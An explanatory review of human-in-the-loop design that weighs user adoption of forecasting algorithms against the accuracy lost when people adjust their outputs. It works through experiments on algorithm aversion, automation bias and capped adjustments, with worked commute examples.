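# Designing human-in-the-loop systems: the trade-off between adoption and accuracy

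## What a human in the loop may do, and how to measure the result

A human-in-the-loop system lets a person act on an algorithm's output before it takes effect. A planner may change a software-generated sales forecast, a judge may depart from a risk score, and a radiologist may call a patient back although a program rated her scan as clear. Organisations build such systems partly because people often refuse to rely on an algorithm they cannot correct, and partly because people sometimes know things about a case that the algorithm lacks. In some fields the law also requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026).

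Letting people change an algorithm's output can also make it worse. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) describes an online experiment in which participants who could adjust an algorithm's recommendation chose it more often, but made less accurate final decisions.

A commuter faces the same problem when her phone forecasts her drive time each morning and she decides when to leave. Some mornings she has private information, meaning facts about the case that the app does not have, such as a lane closed by a burst pipe that she can see from her window. Other mornings she adds ten minutes only because the app was wrong yesterday. An app that allowed no changes would prevent that needless adjustment, but its forecast would also leave out the lane closure, and she might well delete the app.

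### The design options

Designers decide whether to include a person, what that person may do, and what happens when the person does nothing. The last decision is easy to overlook.

| Design | What the person may do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Choose whether to use the algorithm, then change nothing | The output stands |
| Capped adjustment | Move the output by a limited distance, or in a limited number of cases | The output stands |
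| Free adjustment | Replace the output with any value | The output stands |
| Approval | Accept or reject each output | Nothing happens |
| Veto | Stop an output within a set time | The output takes effect |
| Routing | Decide the cases that a rule sends to a person, alone or with the algorithm | The algorithm's own cases go ahead; the person's cases wait |
| Supervision of a running process | Watch a stream of actions, interrupt it or change its settings | The process carries on |

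Approval and veto are one step apart on an influential scale of "levels of automation", which ranks systems by how much authority the machine has: at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that this step changes the person's role in kind, because no decision takes effect without an approver, whereas a person with a veto can only intervene in decisions that would otherwise go ahead. The paper would reserve "human in the loop" for approval and call veto "human on the loop". The broader definition at the head of this section includes both, since both people can act in time. The difference matters a good deal when the person is busy, because an unread approval request holds up a good decision, while an unread veto notice lets a bad one through.

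A supervisor may intervene at different times. She may watch live and step in at once, read the logs every week and change how the system behaves from then on, or set limits in advance. Reading the logs weekly comes too late to change the decisions already made. Baum and Laux use a self-driving car to show that one person can supervise in several of these ways. She confirms each lane change, can override the route the car picks, and cannot stop an emergency brake in the moment, though she may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand.

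### Adoption, accuracy and the two errors of use

Two quantities describe how well a design works. Adoption, or uptake, is how often people choose to use the algorithm when they could do without it. Accuracy is how close the final decisions come to the truth; for the commuter, it is the average gap in minutes between the time she allowed and the time the drive took. Average error can hide a rare but serious mistake. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a reviewer who slightly improves nine hundred small decisions but misses one disaster could do terribly, even with a low average error.

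Low adoption of a good algorithm is often called algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to use an algorithm that people know makes mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) illustrates this with a commute. A driver who leaves her usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late will probably shrug it off. If her GPS had made the same mistake, she would hesitate to trust it again.

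In the first of five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of admissions officers. They forecast how well real MBA students had done, as a percentile of their class, using eight facts about each student. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had 15 practice rounds: one saw the model's forecasts and the true results, one made its own forecasts and saw the results, and one did both. The fourth, a control group, had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more rounds would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

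People who had watched the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, even though it was the better choice in every condition. Its average error in the paid rounds was 22.07 percentiles, against 26.61 for the participants. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and a human forecast saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. The same pattern appeared when people ranked US states by airline passengers, a task in which their error was almost twice the model's. In the smaller of the two runs of that task, however, the pattern was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model do better.

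A loss of confidence in the model may explain this. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among participants who had seen only the model perform. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

Participants in these studies had to use the model for all the paid forecasts or for none of them, so the experiments measure what happens under delegation. The same researchers later found that people were more likely to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts, even within tight limits.

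Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report what looks like the opposite finding. In most of their experiments people made an estimate, received advice and then gave a revised estimate. The outcome was the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A commuter who guesses 20 minutes, reads 30 on her phone and settles on 25 has moved halfway towards the phone's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and all received the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164). Those who believed an algorithm had produced the number gave it an average weight of 0.45, while those who believed it came from other people gave it 0.30. Similar gaps appeared for forecasts of song rankings and of romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to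 predict the attraction result, they expected, on average, aversion to the algorithm.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues told participants nothing about the algorithm's past accuracy, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had not seen the model perform were also fairly willing to choose it. People seem to start out willing to use an algorithm and become less willing once they see it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues reasonably reply that many forecasts take years to resolve, so users never see those mistakes. But for a tool that someone uses every day, the condition in which participants saw the model perform is more realistic.

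People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgment they compare it with. Using the airline task from the earlier paper, Logg and colleagues found that 88% of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. A monitor, the person who reviews an output and may be allowed to change it, nearly always compares the algorithm with her own judgment.

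People who appreciate algorithmic advice may still give it too little weight. When the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, participants gave it a weight of 0.34, although adopting it outright, a weight of 1, would have been more accurate. In a further experiment, 70 US national security professionals heavily discounted advice from any source and were less accurate than lay people who had received the same algorithmic advice. Appointing experts as monitors may therefore not solve the problem.

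Automation bias is the opposite error, in which a person follows an automated output so closely that she misses its mistakes. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, gives a standard definition with two forms. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning. In a commission error, she follows a wrong instruction. Our commuter commits an omission error if her phone shows a clear road and she therefore fails to notice that the bridge is shut. She commits a commission error if she follows the phone's directions past the "road closed" sign.

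The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise protected them only partly. The product was fictitious and the experimenters chose the error rate, so these figures do not estimate error rates in a clinic.

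Writing about automation in general in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse." The same person can make both errors, accepting bad outputs and rejecting good ones. A tester can't detect this from how often she follows the algorithm, and has to look separately at the cases where the algorithm was right and the cases where it was wrong. Gaube and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" for the desired pattern, in which the person intervenes on erroneous outputs and leaves sound ones alone. At its best, it produces what they call "synergy," where the person and the algorithm together do better than either would alone.

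### When adjustments improve a forecast

For numerical forecasts there is an exact test of whether a person's changes beat the algorithm alone. Let e be the model's error, the truth minus the forecast, so that a drive forecast at 30 minutes that takes 40 has e = +10. Let a be the adjustment that the monitor adds to the forecast. The error that remains is e − a, and its square is e² − 2ae + a². Averaging over many cases, with E[ ] for the average, gives

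E[(e − a)²] = E[e²] − 2E[ae] + E[a²]

The first term on the right is the mean squared error of the model alone. The adjustments lower it only if 2E[ae] is larger than E[a²], that is, only if

E[ae] / E[a²] > 1/2

The ratio is the average number of minutes the model was really short for each minute the monitor added, with large adjustments counting for more. At 1 her adjustments are the right size, at 0 they are noise, and below 0 she tends to push the wrong way. The threshold is one half because, in any single case, an adjustment in the right direction helps as long as it is less than twice the error it is meant to correct.

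The table below covers four morning commutes, in minutes. The driver knows about the burst pipe on Monday and a school event on Wednesday. The last two columns show what would happen if she knew the same things but doubled every adjustment.

| Morning | Model error e | Adjustment a | Error left | Doubled adjustment | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +10 | +12 | −2 | +24 | −14 |
| Tuesday | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
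| Wednesday | +4 | +6 | −2 | +12 | −8 |
| Thursday | 0 | −2 | +2 | −4 | +4 |
| Mean squared error | 30 | | 4 | | 70 |

Her original adjustments pass the test. The products ae sum to 144 and the squares a² to 184, a ratio of 0.78. The mean squared error falls from 30 to 4, even though she overshoots on Monday and Wednesday and changes a perfect forecast on Thursday. The doubled adjustments fail, with a ratio of 288/736, or 0.39, and a mean squared error more than twice the model's.

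The monitor therefore needs both good information and moderation in using it. If her ratio is positive but below one half, a simple remedy is to apply only part of each change. When the system multiplies every adjustment by a fraction k, the result beats the model whenever k is less than twice the ratio, and it is best when k equals the ratio. A company can estimate the ratio from records of past adjustments and outcomes.

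No such trick helps a driver who has no private information and only adds yesterday's miss to today's forecast. Her adjustments on these mornings, starting on Monday, would be 0, +10, −2 and +4. The ratio is −0.23, and the mean squared error rises to 74.

A high ratio does not prove that the person is needed, either. If the model underestimates by five minutes every day, a person who always adds five will get a high ratio, but recalibrating the model would fix the same error. Only a person can tell which days differ from the rest.

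Research on forecasting fits this arithmetic fairly well. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) reports that people's adjustments to a computer's forecast can improve accuracy when they add important information that the forecast lacks. Adjustments are likely to do harm when they come from optimism or political interference, or when they account for something the forecast already includes, such as adding ten minutes for rain when the app has already allowed for it. The survey also reports that requiring people to write down their reasons can reduce unnecessary changes. Much of this evidence comes from laboratory studies.

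A cap on the size of adjustments is cruder, but it doesn't require an estimate of the monitor's skill. If a forecast has error e and the monitor adjusts it by a, the absolute error changes from |e| to |e − a|, a difference of at most |a|. So if no adjustment may exceed c in either direction, a single adjustment can't make a forecast better or worse by more than c.

With a cap of five minutes, the heavy-handed driver's adjustments become +5, 0, +5 and −4, and her mean squared error drops from 70 to 11.5, below the model's 30. The moderate driver's error rises from 4 to 8.5, because on Monday she knew about a ten-minute delay and could correct only half of it. For the driver who chases yesterday's miss, the cap lowers the error from 74 to about 50, which is still worse than leaving the app alone. A cap therefore does the most harm where the model makes rare, large errors that the monitor can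 see coming. The bound of c applies to absolute error. In squared error, a wrong-way adjustment can add up to 2c|e| + c², so the damage is greater when the model was already far off.

### Total error when people may opt out

All of this concerns people who use the algorithm. Where use is voluntary, a fair account has to include those who don't:

total error = (share who use it × error with it) + (share who do not × error without it)

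The formula works for mean absolute error and mean squared error, but not for root mean squared error, which does not average across groups in this way.

In Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 1, the model's average error was 22.07 and the participants' was 26.61. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of people use the model when they can't adjust its forecasts. The group's average error is then 0.4 × 22.07 + 0.6 × 26.61, or 24.79. Now suppose that letting people adjust the forecasts doubles uptake to 80%, but their adjustments raise the error of those forecasts to 23.5. The group's average error becomes 0.8 × 23.5 + 0.2 × 26.61, or 24.12. The adjusted forecasts are worse on average than the model's original ones, but the group is more accurate because fewer people rely on their own guesses.

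A design's overall benefit is its uptake multiplied by the advantage each user keeps over going without the algorithm. Doubling uptake makes up for losing up to half of that advantage, so in this example the adjustable design does better as long as its users' error stays below 24.34. Raising uptake from 65% to 70% makes up for losing only about 7% of the advantage. If the algorithm is no better than what people would do without it, extra uptake brings no benefit.

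The calculation also assumes that people who opt out are similar to those who opt in, which may not be true. Those who opt out might have the best private information, in which case their error without the algorithm is lower than average and persuading them to use it gains little. They could just as well be the most overconfident, and would then make the largest changes to the algorithm's output if they used it. An experimenter comparing two designs should therefore measure the final error of everyone offered each design, including those who decline to use it.

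The argument for tolerating adjustments that reduce accuracy depends on people being free not to use the algorithm. If an employer makes the algorithm compulsory and staff actually work from its output, the share of users is 1 under every design, so a right to adjust is justified only if the adjustments improve accuracy.

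## Test-score forecasts that users may adjust within limits

When people may refuse to use an algorithm, a designer can try to persuade them by letting them adjust its output slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested how much adjustment a designer has to allow in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants used nine facts about each of a set of real high-school seniors to forecast the student's percentile on a standardised maths test. A statistical model built on data from thousands of seniors used the same facts, and participants knew that its forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants had no other information about the students, so they could beat the model only by weighing the nine facts better than it did.

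Study 1 took place in a university laboratory, where 288 people each forecast 20 students for a bonus of up to $5. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. People in three of the groups chose once, before the first student, between their own forecasts and the model's:

- The first group could not change the model's forecasts.
- The second could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.
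- The third could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

Anyone in these groups who declined the model never saw its forecasts. People in the fourth group could not decline the model, so they saw every forecast, but they could use it however they liked.

Only 32% of people chose the fixed model, whose forecasts they could not change. When people could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule half of them, 73% did. The three groups with some freedom to change the forecasts also made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses than the fixed group, although they were no better at forecasting. The fixed group did worse because more of its members worked without the model, and people working without it made most of the very large errors.

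People who accepted a cap of 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 4.71 on average, while the fourth group, which had no limit, moved them by 8.18. The groups are only roughly comparable, because the capped users had chosen to use the model and the fourth group included everyone. The fourth group still stayed much closer to the model than people who made forecasts without seeing the model's, whose numbers differed from it by 18.66 on average. Nobody in the fourth group had an average error above 28 percentiles. Seeing the model's forecast before forming their own view seems to anchor people to it, and that alone prevented the worst results.

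### How small the allowance can be

In Study 2, 816 people recruited online did the same task for a bonus of at most 50 cents. The fixed model was chosen by 47%, while 71%, 71% and 68% chose models that they could adjust by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, respectively. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can correct very little in a model that misses by 17.5, yet almost as many people chose that option as chose the 10-percentile one.

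The three percentages are too imprecise to show that the size of the limit doesn't matter. With about 200 people in each group, the true gap between the loosest and tightest limits could plausibly range from 12 points in favour of the loosest to 6 points in favour of the tightest. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people may be slightly sensitive to the limit, and they tested no limits below 2 or above 10.

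The researchers conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care much less about having more of it. They had first thought that people can't tolerate an algorithm's unavoidable errors and would accept it if they could fix them. If fixing errors were the main attraction, the smallest allowance should have drawn far fewer users, but it didn't. People with tighter limits also didn't use all the adjustment they were allowed. Those with a cap of 10 moved forecasts by 5.00 on average, which suggests that many people with a cap of 2 would have used the full 2, but that group's average was only 1.33.

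Other explanations fit these numbers. People who chose the fixed model still had to enter 20 forecasts of their own, which did not count, so a right to adjust the model would have given that work a purpose. They also had to type a sentence saying that they could not change the model's estimates, which may have made the restriction more irritating than it would be in ordinary software.

People are more willing to use a forecast they can adjust, whether it comes from a model or another person. In a supplementary study with 2,014 people, the researchers offered some participants the model's forecasts and others an earlier participant's forecasts, and described both as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person's from 21% to 41%. The two increases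 are statistically indistinguishable, so people seem to dislike committing to anyone else's forecast, not just a machine's. Even when they could not adjust the forecasts, participants were more than twice as likely to choose the model's as the other person's.

### What people chose after seeing the errors

In the first two studies, people chose whether to use the model before they had any experience of it. The same team's 2015 experiments had shown that people lose confidence in a model once they see it err, so people who chose the model because they could adjust it might stop using it after seeing its mistakes. Study 3 tested this with 818 people recruited online, who made two rounds of ten forecasts.

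In the first round, all participants had to use the model. Half had to use its forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. The unchanged forecasts were the most accurate, and significantly more accurate than those from the group that could adjust freely. The error of the group with limited adjustment fell in between and was not significantly different from either. So when everyone had to use the model, letting people adjust its forecasts did not improve accuracy. However, both groups that could adjust were more satisfied than the group that could not, and those with limited adjustment were about as satisfied as those who could adjust freely.

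Participants then learned their average error and chose a method for the second round: the model alone, their own forecasts alone, or adjusting the model's forecasts, with a cap for some participants and no limit for others. Even after learning their error, more than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some way. Of those who had adjusted forecasts under a cap, 53% chose to do so again, as did 51% of those who had adjusted freely.

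People who had been allowed to adjust the model's forecasts were more willing to use the model unchanged later. In the second round, 30% of those who had been free to make changes, with or without a cap, chose the unchanged model, compared with 12% of those who had already had to use it that way. This difference may overstate the effect of adjusting because, as Dietvorst and colleagues point out, people in the second group had made no forecasts of their own and so had no feedback on how badly they might do without the model.

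The second-round errors were as follows.

| Method the participant chose | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model with free adjustments | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts | 24.50 |

These figures do not show how well each method would work for a typical person, because people picked their own method. Those who left the model's forecasts alone may differ in skill or confidence from those who changed them. The 24.50 comes only from people who chose to work without the model after seeing some results, and the others might have done better or worse unaided. The small advantage of capped adjustment over the model alone could also easily be due to chance.

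The paper's best evidence that a cap improves accuracy comes from a comparison that largely avoids the problem. Among the people who had used the unchanged model in the first round, half could choose capped adjustment in the second and half could choose free adjustment, and the two groups differed only in that option. The group offered capped adjustment made significantly smaller errors, counting those who chose another method too. People in that group who adjusted the forecasts moved them by 5.31 percentiles on average, against 8.26 for those who adjusted them in the other group.

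### Whether the extra users make up for the adjustments

The illustration below uses adoption from Study 1 and errors from Study 3 in the total-error formula, which also counts people who decline the model. It therefore mixes a laboratory sample with an online one and treats the errors of people who chose to use the model as if they applied to anyone.

fixed model: 0.32 × 18.20 + 0.68 × 24.50 = 22.5

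capped adjustment: 0.76 × 17.90 + 0.24 × 24.50 = 19.5

Nearly all of the three-point gain comes from more people using the model. If the capped users had only matched the model's error of 18.20, the group's error would still have been 19.7. The group would lose its whole advantage only if those users' error reached about 21.8. But Study 1 had an unusually large jump in adoption. With Study 2's adoption rates of 47% and 71%, the gain shrinks to 1.7 points.

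An adjustment can increase a forecast's absolute error by at most the size of the adjustment, so these studies also allow a worst-case estimate. In Study 2, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles moved them by 1.33 on average. If every adjustment had been in the wrong direction, their average error would have risen from the model's 18.20 to 19.5. With 68% of people using the adjustable model, the average error for the whole group, including those who did not use it, would have been 21.1. The same figure for the fixed model, which 47% used, is 21.5.

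With these borrowed errors, the 2-percentile cap comes out ahead even in the worst case. The same calculation gives 21.9 for the 5-percentile cap and 23.6 for the 10-percentile cap, so those two come out ahead only if people make at least some sensible adjustments. If the size of the allowance really has this little effect on uptake, the smallest allowance is the safest choice for a task like this, where users have no private information.

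### Bicycle rentals and the missing benefit of a cap

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a different task. They asked 280 people recruited online to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, using six facts about the weather and the time. Average demand was 190 bicycles, and participants knew that the model's forecasts were off by 80 on average. One group could use the model only as it stood, another could adjust its forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, and a third saw every forecast and could change it freely. Adoption was 51.1% when the model was fixed and 73.9% when people could adjust it by up to 50 bicycles.

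The researchers also tested whether explaining the model would persuade people to use it. About half the participants saw graphs of how each fact, such as temperature, affected the forecast. Among participants who could then choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the graphs chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors were slightly lower with the graphs, but this difference wasn't significant either, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect that small. Participants saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose whether to use the model, and nobody checked whether they had studied them. A better explanation, given with each forecast, might have a larger effect.

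The average error was 128.3 bicycles with the fixed model, 109.5 with capped adjustment and 100.0 with free adjustment. The fixed model's error was significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly. This seems to conflict with Study 3, where capped adjustment beat free adjustment. The tightness of the cap can't explain the difference, because both caps were about 60% of the model's average error. Private information can't explain it either, because participants had none in either task.

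A more likely explanation is the difference in who each average includes. Nobody in the free-adjustment group could decline the model, so all of them saw its forecasts. In the capped group, 26% declined it and predicted without its help, and the 109.5 average includes their errors. The Study 3 averages of 17.90 and 20.25 include only people who chose to use the model.

A rough calculation assumes that the model missed by its usual 80 bicycles in the experiment, and that people who declined it did equally badly in the fixed and capped groups. The fixed group's average then implies an error of about 179 for people working alone. The capped group's average implies about 85 for people who used the model under the cap, which is better than the 100.0 in the free group. On these assumptions, the cap helped the people who used the model, but opting out added more error to the group's average than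 the cap removed. A designer who can show everyone the forecast might do best to cap adjustments as well, as in the first round of Study 3.

Bohlen and colleagues are more hopeful about free adjustment. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. The researchers take this as a sign that users can find and correct the model's shortcomings. Some probably did, but each person made only 20 predictions, few enough that someone making small random changes would often beat the model by luck. The group that could adjust freely had an average error of 100.0, well above the model's usual 80.

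### A say over the inputs or the method

If users need only some control, a designer could prevent bad adjustments by letting them influence how the model works but not change its forecasts.

Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with 157 students at a German university. The students forecast a share price in ten rounds. The price depended on four factors, which they could see, and a random element. A forecasting computer made the best possible use of the same information. One group could only accept or reject the computer's forecasts. A second could adjust each forecast by up to €5, on a share worth about €100. A third could choose one of four settings, once, for how heavily the computer weighed one factor, market sentiment.

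Of the students who had no influence, 44% chose the computer, compared with 69% of those who could adjust the forecasts and 58% of those who could choose the setting. Only the rise to 69% was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people want the final say over the result, and that influence over the process is not enough. Their data don't quite support this, because the 11-point gap between the two kinds of influence could easily be due to chance in groups of just over 50 people. The students also knew that sentiment was the weakest of the four factors, so they may have seen little value in choosing the setting.

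The adjustments barely reduced accuracy here. The average error was €13.40 for the computer's unadjusted forecasts, €13.52 for people who adjusted them and €18.28 for people who made their own. Across everyone in each group, the average error was €16.18 when students had no influence over the computer's forecasts, €15.14 when they could adjust them and €15.15 when they could choose a setting. The last two groups had almost the same error despite the difference in uptake, partly because the students who declined the computer in the third group happened to be better forecasters than those who declined it in the second.

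Across these experiments, the effect of a limited right to adjust on uptake is fairly consistent.

| Experiment | Limit on adjustment | Chose fixed model | Chose adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | 10 percentiles | 32% | 76% |
| Study 2 | 10, 5 or 2 percentiles | 47% | 71%, 71%, 68% |
| Supplementary study | 5 percentiles | 46% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 50 bicycles | 51% | 74% |
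| Gubaydullina and colleagues | €5 | 44% | 69% |

Every rise is between 21 and 25 points except the 44-point rise in Study 1, the laboratory study. A designer planning a similar system should probably expect a rise of 21 to 25 points.

In experiments on two online platforms, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) tested outcome control (the right to change a model's output) and process control (a say in how the model is built). They describe their results as only partly confirming the earlier work on outcome control, and they point to problems of reproducibility. Process control made people more willing to use a model when they could choose the algorithm that trained it, but not when they could change its input factors. Giving people both outcome and process control worked no better than giving them either one.

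The result on inputs agrees with the share-price experiment, and the result on training algorithms shows that people don't always need the final say on each forecast. People may feel that a forecaster is their own when they choose how it is trained, but not when they only change an input, though neither experiment tests this.

### Correcting the model's mistakes

Users can also influence a model by correcting its mistakes so that it can learn from them. Many products invite such feedback. It might build confidence in the model, as adjusting forecasts did in Study 3, where people who could adjust came to rate the model more highly relative to themselves.

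In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) found the opposite in one setting. Participants worked with a simulated program that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some only marked its answers as right or wrong, while others moved the boxes to the correct place. Those who moved the boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate. It made no significant difference whether they believed the program was learning from their corrections.

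The harm disappeared in two further experiments, in which participants edited a list of the words that best indicated the topic of a text, a task with no single right answer. The type of feedback did not affect trust or perceived accuracy, and participants in every group thought the program was improving, although its accuracy never changed.

People who move a misplaced box can easily see each mistake. In contrast, the people in Study 3 learned only their average error after ten forecasts, and in the word task a change could feel like a matter of taste. If that difference explains the results, letting people correct a program is most likely to discourage them from using it when its errors are obvious and frequent. However, Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust and perceived accuracy rather than use, and people may keep using a program they trust less.

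### A right to override in a pricing game

The experiments so far gave each person one or two chances to choose the algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) offered this choice five times, in a game where the results also depended on a competitor. Participants were paired as competing firms selling the same product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from whichever firm was cheaper and would pay at most 4. The firms had no costs, so they earned most together if both charged 4, but either could gain in the short run by charging 3 and taking all the customers.

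The algorithm had learned to keep prices high without any agreement by playing against copies of itself. It starts by charging 4. If the other firm charges something else, the algorithm drops to 1 and returns to 4 only after both firms have charged 1 in the same round. No strategy earns more against it in the long run than charging 4.

The researchers assigned 100 people to each of three versions. In the first, participants set all prices themselves. In the second, they could hand pricing to the algorithm at the start of each of five games, but then could not intervene until that game ended. In the third, they could instead adopt the algorithm as an adviser and override its suggested price in any round.

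On average, 53% delegated to the algorithm, while 82% adopted it when they could override it. Adoption then fell in both versions, by about five percentage points per game under delegation and two with a right to override. Some of the decline under delegation was reasonable, because in about a third of the markets where only one firm used the algorithm, the other firm repeatedly undercut it and then charged 1 to bring the algorithm's price back up. Firms using the algorithm earned about 21 per round against this tactic, compared with 90 in the other markets where only one firm used it. The undercutters also earned less than if they had charged 4 throughout, and the researchers suspect that many wanted to beat their opponent. Being undercut by a competitor is a different reason to abandon an algorithm than seeing it make a bad forecast, so the decline doesn't apply directly to forecasting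 tools.

The right to override the algorithm reduced the firms' earnings. Two firms that had both delegated pricing to it earned 120 each per round, compared with about 69 each when both had adopted it with a right to override. When the algorithm suggested a price of 4, participants followed it between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. When it suggested 1, between 32% and 43% charged more, which may have seemed sensible but delayed the return to 4.

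Across all participants, including those who declined the algorithm, the average market price was about 2.95 under delegation and 2.21 with a right to override. Firms with the right to override therefore earned roughly a quarter less, although many more of them had adopted the algorithm. By the last game, prices in both versions were below those in the group that had no algorithm, which would benefit customers in a real market.

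In the pricing task, participants could override the algorithm without limit, and the algorithm's advantage depended on both firms following it. One participant's override could therefore start a run of low prices that hurt both firms. A poor adjustment to a test-score forecast makes only that forecast worse.

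## Monitors free to change any forecast: the Zurich experiment

In the test-score experiments, most people who turned the model down had to forecast alone, so letting people adjust its forecasts could raise accuracy simply because fewer of them worked unaided. Sele and Chugunova gave everyone in their online experiment a recommendation, which monitors could change by any amount. Their accuracy figures therefore measure the effect of the adjustments separately from the benefit of attracting more users.

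The 292 participants, from a pool run by the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, made the same test-score forecasts from the same nine facts about each American student. Each participant forecast scores for 20 students in four blocks of five. Before each block, they chose to get recommendations either from the statistical model used in the earlier experiments or from an American who had done the task in a pre-study. Participants knew that both sources missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, but not that the researchers had picked human forecasts within 2 percentiles of the model's.

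The researchers randomly assigned 108 people to delegation, where the recommendation became their forecast unchanged. The other 184 were monitors, who saw the recommendation already filled in and could submit it or replace it with any number. One forecast, drawn at random, determined each person's bonus, which was 15 Swiss francs if that forecast was within 5 percentiles of the truth and fell by 3 francs for each further 5 percentiles of error.

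To check whether people work better with a source they chose, the researchers gave monitors the other source 40% of the time, and told them so at the start. Choosing the algorithm therefore raised a monitor's chance of getting it only from 40% to 60%, whereas in the delegation group the choice was binding. The two groups' choices are harder to compare as a result, because the groups differed in how much the choice affected which source they got, as well as in the right to adjust forecasts.

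Participants received no feedback on accuracy during the task. Sele and Chugunova left it out because in many real uses the outcome isn't known straight away. A university, for example, may wait years to learn whether it admitted the right applicants. Without feedback, participants also never saw the model make mistakes, which is what put people off it in the 2015 experiments.

### What the right to adjust changed

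Under delegation, participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, although it was no better than the other person. Monitors, who could change any forecast, chose it 73% of the time, and most of the difference came from people who chose the algorithm every time. The reported p-value is 0.01, meaning that a gap this large would arise about 1% of the time if the right to adjust had no effect. Treating all 1,168 choices as independent gives roughly the same value, but each person made four of them, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks. A regression with demographic controls also finds the difference.

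The 7-point rise also measures something different from the rises of 21 to 44 points in the earlier forecasting experiments, which tested whether people would use an algorithm at all. In Zurich, the right to adjust applied to both the algorithm's forecasts and the person's, so it could raise the algorithm's share only if people valued that right more for the algorithm's forecasts.

The average error was 17.4 percentiles under delegation and 18.0 among monitors (p = 0.04). Monitors changed 63% of the recommendations and moved forecasts by an average of 6.9 percentiles, counting the ones they left unchanged.

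Each percentile of movement takes a forecast either closer to the truth or further from it. If 6.9 percentiles of movement raised the error by 0.6, then about 3.15 went towards the truth and 3.75, or 54%, went away from it, including any movement past the true value.

The monitors' changes look like guesswork but probably did less damage than random changes would have, because a random change to a nearly correct forecast makes it worse in either direction. As a rough illustration, suppose the recommendations' errors were spread evenly between 0 and 35 percentiles, which would fit both their average and the size of the worst quarter. Moving 63% of the recommendations by 11 percentiles in random directions would then add about 1.1 percentiles to the average error, nearly twice the actual loss. The monitors may have had a little insight but made changes too large to benefit from it. If so, applying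 only a fraction of each change, as the adjustment test suggests, might have turned the loss into a small gain.

A loss of 0.6 is about 3% of the error, and it could depend more on which students were profiled than on which participants took part. Everyone saw the same 20 profiles, and people who delegated could only pick between two nearly identical numbers, so their average error of 17.4 depends almost entirely on those profiles. Another 20 students might have produced a larger loss or none, and recruiting more participants would not show which.

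The monitors were nevertheless more confident in the forecasts they submitted, rating their confidence at 48 on a 100-point scale, compared with 41 under delegation. They also wanted to keep monitoring. Participants answered 75 on average when asked how often a human should remain in the loop for important decisions, from never (0) to always (100).

Sele and Chugunova also report automation bias. Monitors adjusted the algorithm's forecasts as often as a person's, but when they made a change, they moved the person's forecast by about 0.9 percentiles more. This evidence is thin, since the difference is small and only marginally significant once the unchanged forecasts are included. Final forecasts were off by 18.3 percentiles after the algorithm's advice and 17.7 after a person's, a difference that is not significant. In a blog post about the study, Sele and Chugunova write that participants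 were less likely to adjust algorithmic recommendations, but the paper supports only the claim that they made smaller adjustments.

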